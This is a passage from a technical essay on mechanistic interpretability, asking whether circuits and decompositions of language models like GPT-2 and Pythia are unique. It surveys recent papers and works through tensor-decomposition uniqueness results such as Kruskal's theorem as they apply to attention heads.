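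Méloux and colleagues allow for more than one valid explanation of a network. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need to choose between its explanations.

### Different circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) similarly found two sets of connections in GPT-2 that could each perform indirect object identification with every other connection set to zero. After finding the first set, they penalised its connections and searched again. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but GPT-2 chose the right name every time with either one. They conclude that mechanistic explanations of language models are inherently non-canonical.

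Their figures suggest a narrower conclusion. When they removed the first set and left everything else on, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, about chance. Yet the remaining network contained all but 96 of the second set's connections. Either those 96 matter a great deal, or the second set works only when thousands of other connections are off. Either way, the experiment shows that the two sets behave equally under an artificial condition, not that they are independent mechanisms that both operate in the normal model.

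Sometimes circuits that look different seem to share a computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model should predict "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens from different frequency bands. The circuits had different connections for rare and common tokens, but connections specific to one band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared across most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked, which is evidence about the computation as well as the output.

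To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components in six of the models, and in those six their method found differences in both structure and function. The copying result therefore supports a moderate realism, in which the search algorithm picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections for a single mechanism. It doesn't rule out differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

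Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of selected groups of 12 neurons. In one example, a model was asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from a question about who the main character is changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Across three small models, replacing all 12 neurons' activations made the model favour the wrong answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the same effect. This happened mostly when the model had only slightly preferred the right answer, so some of the alternative subsets may just be different ways of reversing a weak preference.

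A circuit can also be stable without being specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were highly consistent, but removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. Researchers who treat two circuits as competing explanations should therefore test them on inputs or interventions where they predict different results.

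### A flexible enough map can fit any algorithm

Interchange interventions are meant to show that a network carries out an algorithm's steps, not just that it gets the same answers. They require an alignment map, which expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

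Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the test excludes almost nothing. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, a perfect alignment exists under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs give the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has activations that can lead to each possible output.
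- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that an activation vector identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can look up whatever value the algorithm would have at that point. The third means that the map can always turn an altered value back into activations that produce the required answer. Together, these assumptions allow the map itself to contain the algorithm, regardless of what the network computes.

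The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. With flexible maps, Pythia models with random weights matched an algorithm for indirect object identification perfectly. A 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage of training. A linear map came close only once training had finished. A perfect score with a flexible map is not evidence that the network runs the same computation as the algorithm.

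The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In one experiment, none of the maps scored above about 50 per cent for an algorithm that simply copied its first input. A fairer test would fit the map on some kinds of sentence, evaluate it on others, and run the same procedure on an untrained network as a control. A realist should expect only the trained network to pass.

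The theorem shows how much depends on assuming linearity, but it doesn't directly undermine neurons, singular vectors or rank-one pieces, which all use linear coordinates. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found such a case in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues think there is already strong evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly.

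### Testing whether two interpretations are equivalent

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm without first describing that algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each model by changing components that don't matter for the task, then check whether the first model's activations are closer to its own variant's or to the second model's. If both models use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer about half the time. The score is 1 if the variant is closer half the time and 0 if it is always closer.

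To check the test, the researchers wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. The researchers turned these into 600 transformers, all at least 96 per cent accurate, so the models behaved nearly the same even when their procedures differed. Pairs of models with the same procedure scored high, pairs with different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorting and a counting model scored only 0.01. On indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier reports that the families use different circuits.

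This is better evidence about computation than matching outputs, but it doesn't solve the uniqueness problem. Sun and Toneva used published circuits to identify irrelevant components when they made variants of the language models. If several circuits are valid, the score could depend on which one they use. They also define equivalence relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because a definition without one gives pathological results. A pluralist would say that in choosing a level, they have already chosen which question to answer.

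Researchers could also test the decomposition methods directly on models with planted algorithms. They could give the 600 transformers, without labels, to people using singular vectors, dictionaries or weight pieces, and see which methods recover the planted steps. Failure would be strong evidence against a method, but success would be weaker evidence for it, since hand-written algorithms may be tidier than learned ones.

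For ordinary models, the nearest substitute is agreement between independent methods. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) divided the 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. The parts recovered known connections between types of attention head involved in indirect object identification. Removing one pair of query and key parts strongly suppressed the attention pattern of one of these head types. This agreement favours realism, but knowing the circuit in advance could have guided the search. A blind comparison on a task without a published circuit would be more convincing.

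### When uniqueness can be proved

A matrix such as W_OV determines its factors only up to an invertible matrix, but a third-order tensor, which is a three-way array of numbers, can have a unique decomposition. We can write one as

T = a_1 ⊗ b_1 ⊗ c_1 + … + a_R ⊗ b_R ⊗ c_R,

where R is the number of terms. A tensor is a stack of matrices, and each matrix in the stack is a weighted sum of the same rank-one terms a_r b_r^T. The vectors c_r contain the weights.

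Suppose an attention layer has two heads with rank-one OV matrices. The first writes along (1, 0) and the second along (1, 1), and they read the first and second coordinates. If both heads give one pair of positions an attention weight of 0.4, the layer applies

P = 0.4 [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

to the source vector. P alone has many possible divisions. Now suppose that at another pair of positions the first head's weight is 0.8 and the second head's is still 0.4. The layer then applies

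Q = 0.4 [[2, 1], [0, 1]].

The eigenvectors of Q P^-1 = [[2, −1], [0, 1]] are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are the two writing directions. They aren't orthogonal, so an SVD of P or Q could not return both.

Joseph Kruskal proved a general condition for uniqueness in 1977. The Kruskal rank of a set of vectors is the largest k for which every choice of k of them is linearly independent. Let k_A, k_B and k_C be the Kruskal ranks of the a's, b's and c's. As *Best approximation on semi-algebraic sets and k-border rank approximation of symmetric tensors* (2013) states the theorem, the terms are unique apart from their order if

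k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2.

Scale can still move between the three vectors within a term. In the example, all three Kruskal ranks are 2, so they sum to 6, the minimum the condition requires. A single matrix is a stack of one, so k_C is at most 1 and the total is at most 2R + 1, which is always below the required 2R + 2.

A tensor can determine more directions than there are dimensions. For example, four terms in three dimensions can have Kruskal ranks of 3, 3 and 4, which add up to the 10 that Kruskal's condition requires for four terms. The three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane don't meet the condition, because their ranks add up to at most 7 and three terms require 8.

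Kruskal's condition is sufficient for a tensor decomposition to be unique, but not in general necessary, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) points out. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) can prove uniqueness in some cases that don't meet it. The weights of a bilinear MLP form a tensor with one term per neuron, and this decomposition may be unique even when Kruskal's condition doesn't hold. At a width of 768, the condition can cover at most 1,151 terms, so it can't establish uniqueness for an MLP with 3,072 neurons.

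### What this implies for attention heads

The papers on tensors come from algebra and signal processing, so applying their results to a transformer's attention is an inference. With the attention patterns frozen, a layer's output comes from the sum of A^h ⊗ W_OV^h over its heads. If we flatten each head's attention matrix A^h into a vector, this sum becomes a third-order tensor.

We can't use Kruskal's theorem to identify directions inside a head. If we split W_OV^h into 64 rank-one terms, all 64 share the same attention vector. Identical vectors aren't independent, so the Kruskal rank of the attention vectors, k_C, is 1 and the theorem's condition fails on every text. We can still change the value coordinates by any invertible matrix without changing W_OV^h.

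Splitting an attention layer into whole heads gives a block term decomposition, which is a sum of terms that each combine one vector with one low-rank matrix. *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (2013) notes that this kind of decomposition often has better uniqueness properties than a sum of rank-one terms. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 12 heads with 64 dimensions each, which add up to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. If all 768 writing directions are linearly independent, all 768 reading directions are too, and no two heads have proportional attention weights, the eigenvector calculation separates the heads, with one group of 64 eigenvectors per head.

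The original heads would then be the only way to write the layer as 12 terms of this form. That is an advantage over singular vectors, but it doesn't show that 12 is the right number. A replacement such as Lorsa uses thousands of terms, and the uniqueness result isn't evidence against it.

The simple guarantee also fails when heads share a function. If two heads contain the same piece M, then

A^1 ⊗ M + A^2 ⊗ M = (A^1 + A^2) ⊗ M.

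The left side has one piece in each head, while the right side has a single piece with a combined attention pattern. Both heads now write in the same directions, so the independence condition no longer holds. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (2018) proves uniqueness under weaker conditions, which may still be enough to separate the heads. But separating them wouldn't tell us whether M is one mechanism or two. Researchers could build a small transformer with some functions in single heads and others spread over several, then compare what tensor methods, Lorsa and parameter decomposition recover.

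### Whether training history can fix the coordinates

A model's function does not determine the coordinates of a head's query and key vectors, but training might still give those coordinates a meaning. Rosario Freytes shows that two models that currently compute the same function can behave differently under further training, so a complete description of what a model computes now may not be enough to predict how training will change it.

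Predicting how fine-tuning will change a head's attention scores requires knowing the query and key weights separately, not only their product. Suppose queries and keys are single numbers, with w_Q = 2 and w_K = 1 in one model, and w_Q = 4 and w_K = 0.5 in another. Both products are 2, so the scores agree. A small step of gradient descent changes the product in proportion to w_Q² + w_K², which is 5 in the first model and 16.25 in the second, so the second model's scores change 3.25 times as fast.

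That doesn't mean the coordinates represent concepts. A short calculation shows that gradient descent with very small steps and no weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) keeps

W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T

constant throughout training. This difference depends on the coordinates, but it only records the random starting weights. Weight decay gradually erases it, which leaves balanced factors that can still rotate together.

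Adam could have a stronger effect because it treats each stored coordinate separately, and it seems to give the residual stream its special axes. To test whether it does the same inside heads, researchers could train models with Adam and with plain gradient descent, then check whether single query coordinates match recognisable features more often than randomly rotated ones do. If this happened only with Adam, training would have picked out axes that the model's function does not determine. Rotating those axes afterwards would still leave every output unchanged, so they would help explain how the model learned and how it might change, but not what it computes now.
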